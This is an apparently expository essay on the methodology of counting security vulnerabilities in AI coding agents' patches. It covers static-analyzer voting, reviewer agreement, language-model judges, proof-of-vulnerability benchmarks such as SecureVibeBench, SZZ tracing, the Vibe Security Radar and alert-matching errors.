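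The independence of Semgrep's alerts therefore depends on which rules the researcher loads. This matters a lot in the study by Sajadi and colleagues, because CodeQL produced few alerts. CodeQL reported nothing in GPT-5.4 nano's patches, so all six candidates there came from Bandit and Semgrep. It produced only 62 alerts for Llama, so at least 123 of the 185 candidates, about two-thirds, came from Bandit and Semgrep alone.

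The vote probably also affected which types of weakness remained. The two most common types among Llama's 135 confirmed vulnerabilities were command injection, with 79, and eval injection, with 39. In eval injection, a program runs text from outside as Python code. Both types usually involve code that a simple pattern can find, such as `eval(...)` or `shell=True`, and Bandit and Semgrep both look for it. A vote between two pattern-based tools would therefore rank these types highest whether or not Llama favours them.

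### What one tool finds alone

A vote also discards a real weakness if only one tool can detect it. In the web application, the agent might have passed the visitor's file name through two functions and then used it to open a file, without any call that looks dangerous by itself. If the researcher used the free version of Semgrep, only CodeQL could follow the name from the request to the file. Its alert might be the best supported, but it would lose the vote two to one.

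The rule is even stricter for code in other languages because Bandit handles only Python. An alert in a JavaScript file counts only if both Semgrep and CodeQL raise it.

Sajadi and colleagues tested for this problem by reviewing 60 alerts that the vote had discarded, 20 from each tool. Six of them pointed to insecure code that a patch had added, four in developers' patches and two in AI-written patches.

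Sajadi and colleagues warn against using this small sample to estimate how many weaknesses the vote missed. The sample also gives the three tools equal weight, although they contributed very different numbers of discarded alerts. But the result matters for the comparison with developers, because the vote discarded well over a thousand alerts each for Llama and the developers, and kept very few of the developers'. If just 1% of the discarded alerts were real, they would add about 13 vulnerabilities to Llama's 135 and about 14 to the developers' 12. Llama would then have less than six times as many vulnerabilities as the developers, instead of eleven times as many.

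Sajadi and colleagues call their counts conservative estimates, and the counts work well as lower limits. If the reviewer's judgments are sound, Llama added at least 135 vulnerabilities under the study's definition, however many the vote missed. A ratio of two lower limits is harder to defend, because the vote may miss a larger share of one side's vulnerabilities than the other's.

A larger sample of the discarded alerts would help settle this. At five minutes each, one person could review all 2,838 alerts for Llama and the developers in about 240 hours, or six working weeks. That is a lot of work but feasible, and a random sample of 300 discarded alerts from each side would take about 50 hours. The vote is more useful in a study with tens of thousands of alerts.

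### More than one reviewer

Deciding whether a check on user input is "adequate" takes judgment, and two competent people can disagree. In the study by Sajadi and colleagues, the first author judged all the security candidates alone. The researchers took more care with a less important task, labelling each GitHub issue as a bug, a feature request or a question. Two people did this independently, and the researchers measured how well their labels matched.

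The difference between Llama and the developers was there before the review, so the use of a single reviewer can't explain it. SWE-agent's result depends more on the reviewer, who rejected 50 of its 54 candidates. A second reviewer who accepted four of those 50 would have doubled the count from four to eight.

A blind review hides facts that could influence the reviewer's judgment. Here it is especially important to hide who wrote the patch and what the other reviewer decided. A reviewer who expects agents to write unsafe code may give the benefit of the doubt to a developer's patch but not to an agent's. The other reviewer's answers are easy to hide, but hiding the author is difficult because a diff of 500,000 lines, or a leftover script called `reproduce.py`, makes it easy to guess that an agent was involved.

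Researchers often measure the agreement between two reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when few alerts are real. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 alerts, each calls ten of them real, and they give the same answer on 90. Two people who each picked ten alerts at random would agree on about 82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The reviewers agree on only five of the fifteen alerts that at least one of them called real.

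*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 between two researchers who independently inspected a sample of 335 pull requests by agents. But they were deciding whether a pull request's main purpose was to improve security, which is usually easier than deciding whether an attacker could get past a check. Their high agreement doesn't show that reviewers would agree on the second question. Agreement also doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since both may have followed the same mistaken rule.

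### Checking a sample

When there are too many alerts to review, researchers can check a random sample and use it to estimate how many are real. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 alerts and confirms 60. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the share of real alerts is about 50% to 69%, so a study with 10,000 alerts could plausibly have anywhere from about 5,000 to 6,900 real ones. Two agents with precision estimates of 55% and 65% from samples of this size might have the same true precision.

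Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many alerts. The calculation also assumes that the alerts are independent, which is often false. If one large diff produced 30 of the 100 alerts, all from the same repeated mistake, the reviewer has effectively judged far fewer than 100 cases. Sampling pull requests instead of alerts, and accounting for the grouping in the calculation, keeps the interval from being too narrow.

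*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports this kind of uncertainty clearly, although it studies follow-up fixes to agents' pull requests, not security. A language model labelled which later changes were fixes, and a researcher rechecked a sample. Of 60 "fix" labels, 54 were correct, which the study reports as 90% with a 95% interval of 80% to 95%.

Sajadi and colleagues reviewed every candidate, so their review has no sampling error, but the long-run rates are still uncertain because there were few vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities occur independently and at random, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 for the same number of issues. Finding three vulnerabilities from GPT-5.4 nano and two from the developers on the same issues is therefore no evidence that their rates differ.

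### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read thousands of alerts and the surrounding code for much less than a person would cost. If its judgments were good enough, researchers could review every alert and skip the vote between tools, but the model's errors would then become part of the measurement. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) argues that a model judge's accuracy limits how meaningful any figure based on its verdicts can be. A security engineer confirmed that paper's results by hand.

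*SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) is a benchmark for this task. An agent gets a repository and a list of suspicious places in the code, and must label each place a "true positive" or "false positive". The 299 true positives are publicly reported vulnerabilities, and the 2,438 false positives are Semgrep alerts from the same repositories.

Nobody reviewed most of those 2,438 alerts. Feiglin and Dar labelled an alert false if it had a different weakness type from the reported vulnerability and was not in the same function as any known one. This rule would mislabel a real weakness that nobody had reported. They manually checked only a few of the cases that every model got wrong, and found those labels correct.

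Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a prompt that a security researcher had helped write, did best, with a precision of 16.9% and a recall of 58.2%. It labeled about 174 of the 299 real vulnerabilities as true positives, along with about 856 of the 2,438 presumed false alarms. Labeling every entry a true positive would have given a precision of 10.9%, the share of entries that were real.

Feiglin and Dar's main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four kinds of outcome: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN).

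MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Gemini scored 0.148, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The models tested date from 2025, and each ran once per set-up, so the low scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 could do.

The benchmark has a deeper problem, which newer models would not solve. Its true and false positives come from different sources, so a program might tell them apart without analyzing security. Feiglin and Dar tested this by training simple classifiers on numerical summaries of the entries. On repositories not used in training, the best classifier scored 0.26, well above Gemini's 0.148. It did better than every agent without opening the repository, although it was trained on the benchmark's own labels and tested on only about a quarter of the entries. Feiglin and Dar take the score as a sign that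 such shortcuts have only limited success, but a high score on this benchmark would still need careful interpretation.

They also found that the prompt can change a model's verdict, which matters for any study that uses models for triage. One entry was a website check that was supposed to prevent redirects to other sites but failed to block addresses beginning with two slashes, such as `//evil.com`. With a simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred from the variable name `pathname` that the value could only be a file path, and labeled the code safe. With the security researcher's prompt, the same model examined the check and found the gap.

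Different models also tended to be right or wrong on the same entries, so a vote between models has the same weakness as a vote between Bandit and Semgrep.

Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (*Trust but Verify?*, 2026) used models as judges on a much larger scale, with 16,112 file changes from 4,022 agent pull requests. The models checked the added lines in high-risk files, such as shell scripts and automated build settings, for "security smells", meaning patterns that indicate risk. This review did not start from a static analyzer's alerts. The models found at least one smell in 38.9% of the pull requests, and 82.3% of the smells concerned the software supply chain. A typical example is a build that downloads another program without specifying an exact version.

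Sakib and colleagues used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and kept a smell if either model reported it. This finds more smells than a majority vote would, but also keeps both models' false positives. The combined judge had a precision of 90.8%, a recall of 77.5% and a kappa of 0.789 when compared with human labels for 376 file changes. The blog post *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that two people labelled the changes independently and a third settled disagreements.

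Only the changes that the models flagged count towards precision, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The published figures imply roughly 80 flagged changes, which gives a 95% interval for precision of about 82% to 95%.

This precision also measures only how often people agreed that the code fitted the definition of a smell, not how often it was dangerous. Sakib and colleagues looked more closely at 272 reports of passwords and keys in the code and found that only 74 (27.2%) were genuine credentials. Human collaborators, not the agents, had added about 50 of those 74 to the agents' pull requests.

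Model judges seem to do better when they have a known answer to compare with. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a model to decide whether a reported flaw matched the evidence for a known vulnerability. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 random reports without seeing the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the model on 48 (95% interval about 87% to 99%). The model's two errors were both matches it had rejected. The researchers also checked every match the model had accepted in the whole study and found one mistake. But a new agent diff comes with no known vulnerability to match, so a model would probably be less accurate there.

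If researchers know a judge's precision and recall, they can estimate the number of real cases by multiplying the number flagged by precision and dividing by recall. With the figures from Sakib and colleagues, this gives about 17% more file changes with a smell than the models flagged, because missed cases outnumbered false positives. To compare agents in this way, researchers would need a separate human-labelled sample for each agent, since a judge may miss more in one agent's code than in another's.

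## The case for counting only demonstrated vulnerabilities

On the strictest view, nobody should attribute a vulnerability to an agent until someone has triggered it or a public advisory has confirmed it. Sajadi and colleagues had to assume that an attacker's input could reach the code they reviewed. People who hold the strict view want evidence for that assumption in each case.

Hanqing Zhao founded a project at Georgia Tech to track disclosed vulnerabilities in AI-written code. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao complained that everyone calls such code insecure but nobody was keeping count. *The Security Cost of 'Vibe Coding'* quotes Zhao more fully, as wanting to count "real vulnerabilities affecting real users" rather than benchmark results or hypothetical cases.

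Researchers can apply this standard in a controlled test by attacking code that an agent has just written. They can also start from a vulnerability that is already public and search the history of the faulty code for signs of an agent.

### What a proof of vulnerability shows

A proof of vulnerability is an input or program that triggers a specific vulnerability when the code runs. For the web application with the `run_command` helper, it could be a script that uploads an image named `photo.png; touch proof.txt` and checks whether the server has a new file called `proof.txt`. If it does, the visitor's text reached the shell and ran as a command. Nobody has to judge whether the application's checks on file names were adequate, and it doesn't matter which analyzers reported the line.

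The build script that runs `git status` takes no text from outside, so nobody could write a proof for it and it would not be counted. The library is harder to judge because a researcher could write a small program that imports it and passes in a dangerous string, but this would show only that somebody could build an unsafe program on top of the library. Researchers still have to decide what access an attacker would realistically have.

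Memory errors suit this standard best. A faulty C or C++ program can read or write outside the memory reserved for it, and testing tools can stop the program when that happens, so the test gives a clear yes or no. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, finds many such errors by running open-source programs on huge numbers of altered inputs. The ARVO database collects such vulnerabilities, each with an environment for reproducing it.

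### Giving an agent the task that a developer got wrong

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, used these two sources to build 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects. They wanted to know whether an agent given the same job as a human developer, in the same version of the code, would introduce the same vulnerability.

Each task starts from the parent of the commit that introduced the vulnerability. The agent gets the whole repository, with 2,845 files on average, and a roughly 200-word description of what the developer was trying to do. A language model wrote these descriptions from the commit message, the developer's change and related discussion, and was instructed not to mention vulnerabilities or give away the implementation. The developers' changes averaged 42.5 lines in about two files.

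The difficulty is finding the introducing commit, because the people who fix a vulnerability rarely record where it came from. Chen and colleagues first used a version of SZZ, an algorithm that looks up which earlier commit last changed the lines that the fix changed. It is quick but often wrong, so they then ran the proof of vulnerability on three versions of the code:

- On the commit that fixed the vulnerability, the proof had to fail.
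- On the candidate commit, it had to succeed.
- On the candidate's parent, it had to fail.

The proof fails on the fixed version, which shows that it triggers this vulnerability and not something else. It works on the candidate commit but not on the parent, which shows that the vulnerability became triggerable with that commit.

Chen and colleagues began with 4,993 vulnerabilities, and SZZ produced a usable candidate for 1,632. Only 254 of those candidates (16%) met all three conditions. SZZ was not necessarily wrong about the other 84%, since a candidate could also fail because the old version no longer builds or because the proof reaches the flaw through code that developers added later. Chen and colleagues then dropped 22 cases that lacked a working functional or security test, and more than half of the remaining 232 because they were too complex or had unsuitable descriptions or tests.

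The strict selection makes each remaining case more trustworthy but also limits what the results can show. A human developer introduced a vulnerability in each of the 105 tasks, so the human failure rate is 100% by design. An agent that avoided the flaw in half of the tasks would look much safer than the developers, but a second group of developers might have avoided it just as often. The benchmark measures whether agents repeat known human mistakes. To compare agents with human developers in general, researchers would have to give the same tasks to other developers.

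### Why a new alert makes a patch only suspicious

Chen and colleagues put each patch into one of four classes:

| Class | Passes the functional tests | Proof of vulnerability | New Semgrep alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | No | Not considered | Not considered |
| Correct but vulnerable | Yes | Succeeds | Either |
| Correct but suspicious | Yes | Fails | Yes |
| Correct and secure | Yes | Fails | No |

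They added Semgrep because a proof tests for only one flaw, and an agent may avoid the developer's mistake but make a different one. In one task, the program had to write its output to a temporary directory. The developer's code just wrote the file. SWE-agent, using the model DeepSeek-V3.1, also passed a `mkdir -p` command to the operating system's shell to make sure the directory existed. Semgrep reported possible command injection, the same type of weakness as the one in the `run_command` helper. A proof written for the developer's memory error could not have detected this.

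However, the alert does not establish that an attacker could control the command, so Chen and colleagues call such patches suspicious rather than vulnerable. They checked this choice by inspecting 120 flagged pieces of code, 40 from each of three agents. About 11% were vulnerable, 39% were risky under certain conditions and 50% were not vulnerable. Chen and colleagues report a false alarm rate of around 50%, which counts the risky cases as correct alerts. If only the vulnerable cases counted, the false alarm rate would be about 89%.

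Some of the alerts were also due to the task rather than the agent. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues found that 4.9% of patches were suspicious when they compared the code before and after the agent's change, and 2.6% when they compared the agent's finished code with the developer's. So in nearly half of the suspicious patches, the developer's version had the same alerts.

### How many patches fell in each class

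The published percentages for two commercial agents correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Agent and model | Correct and secure | Correct but suspicious | Correct but vulnerable | Incorrect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 20 | 6 | 23 | 56 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 5 | 28 | 54 |

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, with 49 correct patches, 25 of them also secure. Across the 15 combinations of three agents and five models in the main experiments, an average of 11.6% of patches were both correct and secure. The models are all from 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that these percentages are a poor guide to how agents perform in late 2026.

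The vulnerability rate depends heavily on the denominator. Codex's 23 vulnerable patches are 22% of the 105 tasks but 47% of the 49 patches that worked. The 47% figure is more relevant to a project that merges only working code. The 22% figure depends partly on programming ability, because incorrect patches get no security verdict. As an agent gets better at programming, more of its patches are tested for security, so this rate can rise even if its working code is no less secure.

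The functional test is also biased. Chen and colleagues call a patch incorrect if it behaves differently from the developer's patch on any test, but the developer's patch introduced the vulnerability. An agent whose code rejects a malformed file that the developer's code would process could fail a test for being more careful. The claim by Chen and colleagues that a patch that fails the tests is definitely not correct holds only if none of the tests depends on the unsafe behaviour.

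A task from rawspeed, a library that reads camera image files, raises a different problem. The description asked the agent to set a lower limit on a calculated value and to "ensure (with an assert)" that it did not exceed a maximum. An assert stops the program if a condition is false, so the vulnerability is that an attacker can crash the program with a file that pushes the value above the maximum. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the instruction literally, and its patch counted as vulnerable. Another coding agent, Aider with DeepSeek-V3.1, also capped the value, so the assert could no longer fail.

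A demonstration can show that a vulnerability exists without establishing who is responsible for it. The proof shows that the OpenHands patch can crash, but the request nearly specified the flaw, so it seems unfair to blame only the agent.

### Other benchmarks that attack the code

BaxBench, CWEval and SusVibes also judge code by running it, but they differ in where the code and the attacks come from.

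In BaxBench, a model writes the whole server side of a web application from a specification, and the benchmark attacks it with exploits written by experts. The specification fixes the addresses and inputs the application must accept, so experts can prepare attacks before seeing the code. Vulnerabilities are also easy to attribute to the model because there is no earlier code. CWEval tests single functions, checking both whether they work and whether they are secure.

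SusVibes is closer to an agent's everyday work because the agent edits several files in an existing repository. According to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), SusVibes turns commits that fixed vulnerabilities into tasks with functional and security tests, starting from the version just before the fix. Chen and colleagues object that the vulnerability usually entered the project earlier, so the agent sees different code and a different request from the developer who introduced it. This is a good objection if the aim is to learn whether agents repeat human mistakes, but it matters much less if the aim is only to learn whether the agent's code is exploitable.

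According to Chen and colleagues' comparison, none of the three can detect new flaws outside its prepared tests. Chen and colleagues added an analyzer, but this brings back the uncertainty that running the code was supposed to remove.

The tests can also be faulty. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* had five security experts correct its draft materials, and checked every task with a reference solution and an empty one. The empty solution is a useful check because it has nothing to attack, so a benchmark with only security tests would give it a perfect score.

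### What a failed attack leaves open

Critics of the strict view point out that a failed exploit doesn't show that code is safe, because a proof of vulnerability is written for one version of the code. Suppose the developer's program reserved 64 bytes for a name without checking its length, and the proof supplies a 70-byte name. If the agent reserved 128 bytes and also omitted the check, the proof would fail, although a 200-byte name would still cause an overflow. Unless Semgrep reported the missing check, SecureVibeBench would class the patch as secure.

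The usual reply is to treat only successful attacks as evidence, since they establish that the code has a vulnerability. Code that withstands an attack may still be vulnerable, so the researcher can publish the number of demonstrated vulnerabilities as a minimum, without calling the remaining patches secure.

As with the vote between tools, a minimum works for a single count but less well for a comparison. Code very similar to the developer's will be easy to attack with a proof made for the developer's code. Another agent might make the same mistake in a program with a different structure, where the proof fails and the vulnerability isn't counted. Models may also have seen the original project in training, which could make their code more similar to it. Chen and colleagues think this had little effect on their results, because two related benchmarks showed no significant difference between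 tasks from before and after the models' training data ended.

A better remedy is to look for inputs that fit the agent's own code. Researchers could fuzz every finished patch for the same number of hours, generating altered inputs and running the code on them, as OSS-Fuzz does. This would catch the 200-byte name and might find flaws nobody had anticipated. It would still miss most flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a page that shows one customer's orders to another.

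### Tracing a disclosed vulnerability to its origin

Benchmarks cover only tasks that researchers chose. To learn about vulnerabilities in released software, researchers can start from public security advisories. Many advisories have a CVE number, which identifies one vulnerability in one product. Some also link to the commit that fixed the vulnerability.

Researchers can work backwards from the fix with SZZ, a method named after the initials of the three researchers who published it in 2005. The basic version uses Git's `blame` command, which shows the commit that last changed each line. If a fix replaces `subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True)` with a safer call, `blame` leads to the agent's commit that added the original line.

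This can go wrong in several ways. If someone has since changed the line's indentation, `blame` returns that harmless edit. If the fix only adds a missing check, there is no deleted line to trace.

SZZ can also identify the right line but attribute the vulnerability to the wrong commit. Suppose only the build script called `run_command` when the agent wrote it, and a developer later called it from the upload handler. The fix rewrites `run_command`, so SZZ attributes the vulnerability to the agent's commit. The proof that uploads a file with a malicious name would fail on that commit and succeed on the developer's, so Chen and colleagues' procedure would reject the agent's commit as the origin. Someone counting vulnerabilities would therefore blame the developer's commit, though someone counting weaknesses could reasonably blame the agent's.

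SZZ's error rate depends on the version and the data. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used a popular implementation in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* and cited an earlier evaluation in which it had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67. In that evaluation, about six in ten of the commits it flagged were wrong, and it missed about a third of the right ones.

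Newer versions of SZZ first use language models to understand the fix. *MAS-SZZ* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that works out the root cause from the advisory and the fix, selects the lines related to it, and searches the history. Across several datasets and programming languages, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was up to 65% higher than that of the best earlier version.

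### A comparison of agents and people with SZZ

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used SZZ to compare 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, from the same popular Python projects and the same periods. They looked for later commits with words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix" in the message, and traced these back to the pull requests that introduced the problem. The results therefore cover bugs of all kinds, and vulnerabilities are probably a small part of them.

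They divided the time each project had used agents into four equal periods. In every period, SZZ traced bugs to a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the people's. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period (p = 0.021), and it was tiny even then (Cramér's V = 0.068, where 0 means no association).

Errors in tracing bugs to pull requests can make agents and people appear to introduce bugs at about the same rate even when their true rates differ. Suppose that 10% of people's pull requests and 20% of agents' introduce a bug. Suppose also that SZZ finds 67% of the bug-introducing requests in each group, has a precision of 0.39 for people's requests, and wrongly flags the same share of the other requests in both groups. SZZ would then flag about 17% of people's requests and 23% of agents', a ratio of about 1.3 instead of the true ratio of 2.

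The two groups also did different work. Documentation was the most common task in the agents' pull requests, and a change to a manual is unlikely to introduce a bug. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched the groups by project and period but not by task.

They also found that the agents' rate fell significantly between the second and third periods, and suggested better models or more experienced reviewers as possible reasons. A simpler explanation is that people had less time to find and fix bugs in the newer code before data collection ended in November 2025. Any study that traces later fixes has this problem, and it is worse for vulnerabilities, which can stay hidden for years.

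### Vibe Security Radar

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* applies the same approach to public vulnerabilities. By 24 March 2026, it had scanned 46,831 advisories published since May 2025 and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code. It rated 43 of these high or critical.

The method page of Vibe Security Radar describes six stages. The software collects advisories from public databases, looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability, and uses `blame` to find the commits that may have introduced it. It then searches those commits for signs of 40 AI tools. A language model reads the fix to work out what the vulnerability was, then judges whether the AI-marked commit introduced it or only touched the same file.

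In SecureVibeBench, researchers know that the agent wrote the patch, and they trigger the vulnerability themselves. The Radar covers released software, but it has to infer who wrote the code and which commit caused the problem. An advisory is also weaker evidence than a successful attack, because it may not include a working exploit, and GitHub has not reviewed some of the advisories the Radar uses.

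Only about 11,200 of the 46,831 advisories (24%) had a fix that the software could use, so most were excluded before the search for AI began. The 78 cases are 0.17% of all the advisories and 0.7% of those with a usable fix, but neither figure is the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao described an earlier count of 74 as a lower bound, not a ratio, and said that the project could not detect AI in the other advisories, but that this did not mean people had written the code.

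Zhao's example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. AI appears to have written much of it, but most of the traces are gone, and the Georgia Tech researchers could confirm only about 20 cases. Researchers can also overcount, since a trace of an agent somewhere in a project doesn't prove that the agent wrote the faulty lines. For this reason, *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of the commits that fix vulnerabilities, uses only the term "candidate" AI involvement.

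Those 20 or so cases also made up more than a quarter of the 74. Five of the ten newest entries on the March dashboard were from OpenClaw too. Security researchers look for flaws in software that many people use, so an obscure project with the same flaws may never get an advisory. Supporters can answer that flaws in widely used software do more harm, so a count weighted towards them is still useful. But it is a poor basis for comparing agents, because an agent will look worse if the developers of closely watched projects happen to prefer it.

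The delay between introducing a vulnerability and disclosing it makes trends hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine reported 6 new AI-linked vulnerabilities in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Agents may have been writing more code, but people may also have been searching harder for flaws, or the Radar may have become better at tracing them. The counts also go by disclosure date, and the faulty code may be much older. A fairer comparison would group vulnerabilities by the date of the commit that introduced them and count only those disclosed within a fixed period after it, such as twelve months. With a twelve-month period, any result would be at least a year old.

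On its page explaining the project's software, Georgia Tech SSLab calls the project's numbers "a strict lower bound" but also warns that they may contain errors. A strict lower bound can't include false cases. The same page gives a precision of about 80% for an early screening step, after which a more capable AI agent investigates each remaining case. If the final list were only that precise, about 62 of the 78 cases would be real. The missing cases probably far outnumber the false ones, so 78 is likely below the true total, though nobody has proved it.

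The two descriptions of the method also give the model slightly different criteria. On the method page, the criterion is whether an AI-written commit introduced the vulnerability, and on the software's page it is whether AI-written code helped to cause it. The second criterion would include the helper that became dangerous only when a developer connected it to the upload handler.

To turn the count into a rate, researchers could divide the number of vulnerabilities traced to marked commits by the number of marked commits in the same projects. This would avoid treating unmarked AI code as human-written, although developers who remove the marks may use agents differently from those who leave them in.

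The Georgia Tech researchers could also check the causes directly, using SecureVibeBench's procedure. For each of the 78 cases, someone would write a proof of vulnerability and run it on the suspected commit, its parent and the fix. Nine of the ten newest entries are in TypeScript, JavaScript or Go, and many involve faulty permission checks, so the proofs would have to be custom attacks instead of inputs that crash a program. If each case took a day, one person could finish in about four months.

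## Whether a new alert was caused by the agent's change

A list of new alerts does not show whether the agent wrote the flagged code. Suppose that a researcher's software compares Bandit's reports from before and after an agent's change, and lists a call with `shell=True` as new. The agent may have written the call. The call may also be years old, and the software failed to match it to the earlier report because the agent renamed the function around it. Or another developer may have written it while the agent was working, or a person may have added it to the agent's pull request afterwards.

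### Matching alerts in layers

*Tracking Static Analysis Violations Over Time to Capture Developer Characteristics*, by Avgustinov, Baars and colleagues, describes the standard way to match alerts. They worked at Semmle, which first developed CodeQL, and wanted to attribute each alert to the developer who introduced it. In *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings*, Li and Yang (2022) rebuilt this matching algorithm and measured its errors.

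The algorithm takes each alert from the earlier version and looks for a partner in the later one. It has four tests, which it tries in this order:

- The exact test requires the same rule, the same line numbers and the same class, method and variable names.
- The location test still requires the names to agree but lets the line numbers differ. It uses the diff to find where the corresponding stretch of code starts in each version, then measures how far each alert is from that start. The two distances may differ by at most three lines.
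- The snippet test also requires the same names, and the flagged code must be identical. It can be anywhere in the class or method.
- The hash test is for code that someone has moved or renamed. It splits the flagged code into words and symbols, and accepts a pair if either the first few or all the remaining ones are the same.

In files that the change did not touch, the algorithm uses only the exact test. It pairs each alert at most once, and labels unpaired alerts in the earlier version as removed and those in the later version as new.

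One early mistake can cause several others. Li and Yang show this with a Java file that has three alerts of the same type, on lines 201, 203 and 205. The alerts are on calls that compare `a`, `b` and `c`, respectively, with `null`. Edits higher up in the file move the calls down four lines, to 205, 207 and 209. The calls themselves haven't changed, so the correct result is no new alerts and no removed ones.

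The exact test runs first and finds an alert on line 205 in both versions. It pairs them, although the earlier one concerns `c` and the later one concerns `a`. This leaves the old alert on line 201 without its correct match. The algorithm then classifies the old alerts on lines 201 and 203 as removed and the alerts on lines 207 and 209 as new. If an agent had made those edits, a researcher would wrongly attribute two new alerts and two repairs to it.

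### How often matching fails

Li and Yang applied the algorithm to four Java projects (Guava, JClouds, Kafka and Spring Boot), which they scanned with two analyzers, PMD and Spotbugs. Two researchers then checked 3,451 alerts that the algorithm had labeled new or removed. Of the 1,445 labeled new, 999 (69.1%) were new and the other 446 had already been in the code. Of the 2,006 labeled removed, 1,278 (63.7%) had actually been removed.

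Precision for new alerts ranged from 31.9% for PMD on Guava to 96.3% for Spotbugs on Spring Boot. That range is too wide for a researcher to correct a count of new alerts by multiplying it by 0.69.

Li and Yang traced the errors to four causes and built an improved tracker, StaticTracker, to deal with them:

| Cause of the false "new" or "removed" label | Errors, standard algorithm | Errors, StaticTracker |
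|---|---:|---:|
| Renamed classes, methods or variables | 437 | 78 |
| Code that moved up or down | 366 | 32 |
| Large rewrites | 285 | 68 |
| Unstable names in compiled code | 86 | 8 |

Renaming causes the most trouble because the first three tests require names to stay the same. The hash test doesn't, but it often fails if the developer also edited nearby code, which developers tend to do when renaming. The unstable names affect SpotBugs because it reads compiled code, where the compiler generates names for some elements. Bandit and Semgrep avoid this problem because they read source code.

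StaticTracker uses a separate program to detect renaming and updates the old alerts' names before matching. It also strips the changeable numbers from names the compiler generates. It gives each possible pair one point each for passing the location and snippet tests, then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total instead of accepting the first pair that passes a test. In the example, the old alert on line 201 and the later one on line 205 have the same text, so they earn a snippet point that the false pair on line 205 does not.

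Of the 1,072 alerts StaticTracker classified as new, 996 (92.9%) were new. Its combined precision for new and removed alerts was 90.3%, compared with 64.4% for the standard algorithm. The combined figure is strict because it also counts a removed alert as an error if the tracker was wrong about whether a developer had fixed the problem. On a fresh sample of 2,014 commits from the same projects, combined precision was 90.2%.

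The tracker can also make the opposite mistake of pairing a new alert with an old one and so hiding it, which precision doesn't measure. Li and Yang checked 384 of the more than six million alerts that StaticTracker had called unchanged and found no errors. But zero errors in 384 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.8%, or roughly 47,000 hidden alerts. Most of the six million were probably in code that nobody had edited, where matching is easy, so a sample from edited files would be more informative.

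The study also found that developers had fixed only 138 (11%) of the 1,278 alerts that had truly disappeared. The rest disappeared for other reasons, such as the deletion of the surrounding code. Liu and colleagues count every unmatched old alert as fixed, so an agent that deletes an obsolete module is credited with fixing any alerts in it. This approach is reasonable for measuring how many weaknesses remain in the project, but it provides poor evidence that the agent can fix them.

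All of these figures come from Java code, and they mostly concern code-quality alerts. One common PMD alert, for example, flags text repeated within a file. Such alerts are easy to confuse because nearly identical ones often appear close together. Security alerts are rarer and so may be easier to match, and 69.1% is not an estimate for Semgrep or Bandit.

Liu and colleagues used software to check whether alerts in AI-written code survived to the latest version of a repository. It looked for the same rule with similar code around it. Two of them checked 99 alerts by hand and found that the software was right about 84.8% of them. It had found 81.2% of the alerts that really survived. This is harder than comparing a commit with its parent, because months of edits may lie between the two versions. Their manual checks covered whether each alert was real and whether it survived, but not whether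 it was new when the agent made the commit.

### Why agents' changes may be harder to match

StaticTracker eliminated 91% of the errors caused by moved code but only 76% of those caused by large rewrites, and some agents rewrite a lot of code. In the study by Sajadi and colleagues, the 11 OpenHands patches with confirmed vulnerabilities added or modified 344 files on average, compared with about 11 for all OpenHands patches. Matching may therefore be least reliable for the patches that contribute most to the count.

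How a model delivers its code also affects whether old alerts are mistaken for new ones. Sajadi and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for complete files, because models working without an agent's tools often produce diffs that don't apply properly. A model that writes out a 600-line file to change three lines may also reorder functions or rename a variable. Each old alert that can't be matched after these changes counts as new. Developers don't usually retype whole files, so matching errors could make Llama look worse than the developers even if both introduced vulnerabilities at the same rate. A human reviewer can catch some of these errors. When Sajadi and colleagues reviewed a sample of discarded alerts, they excluded insecure code that was there before the patch, a step that perfect matching would have made unnecessary.

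Suppose an agent adds the `run_command` helper to the utilities file, which already has five `shell=True` calls, and also moves the file to a new folder. GitHub's matching requires the file path to stay the same, so all six calls would count as new. An agent that made the same edit without moving the file would get one new alert. Comparing the two agents by their new alerts would then mostly measure how often they move files.

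Researchers can test for this directly by taking a set of repositories, making changes that can't affect security, such as renaming functions and moving files, and running the usual differential scan. Any new alert is then a matching error. The test needs no human review, and it would show how much an agent's tendency to rewrite code could add to its count of new alerts.

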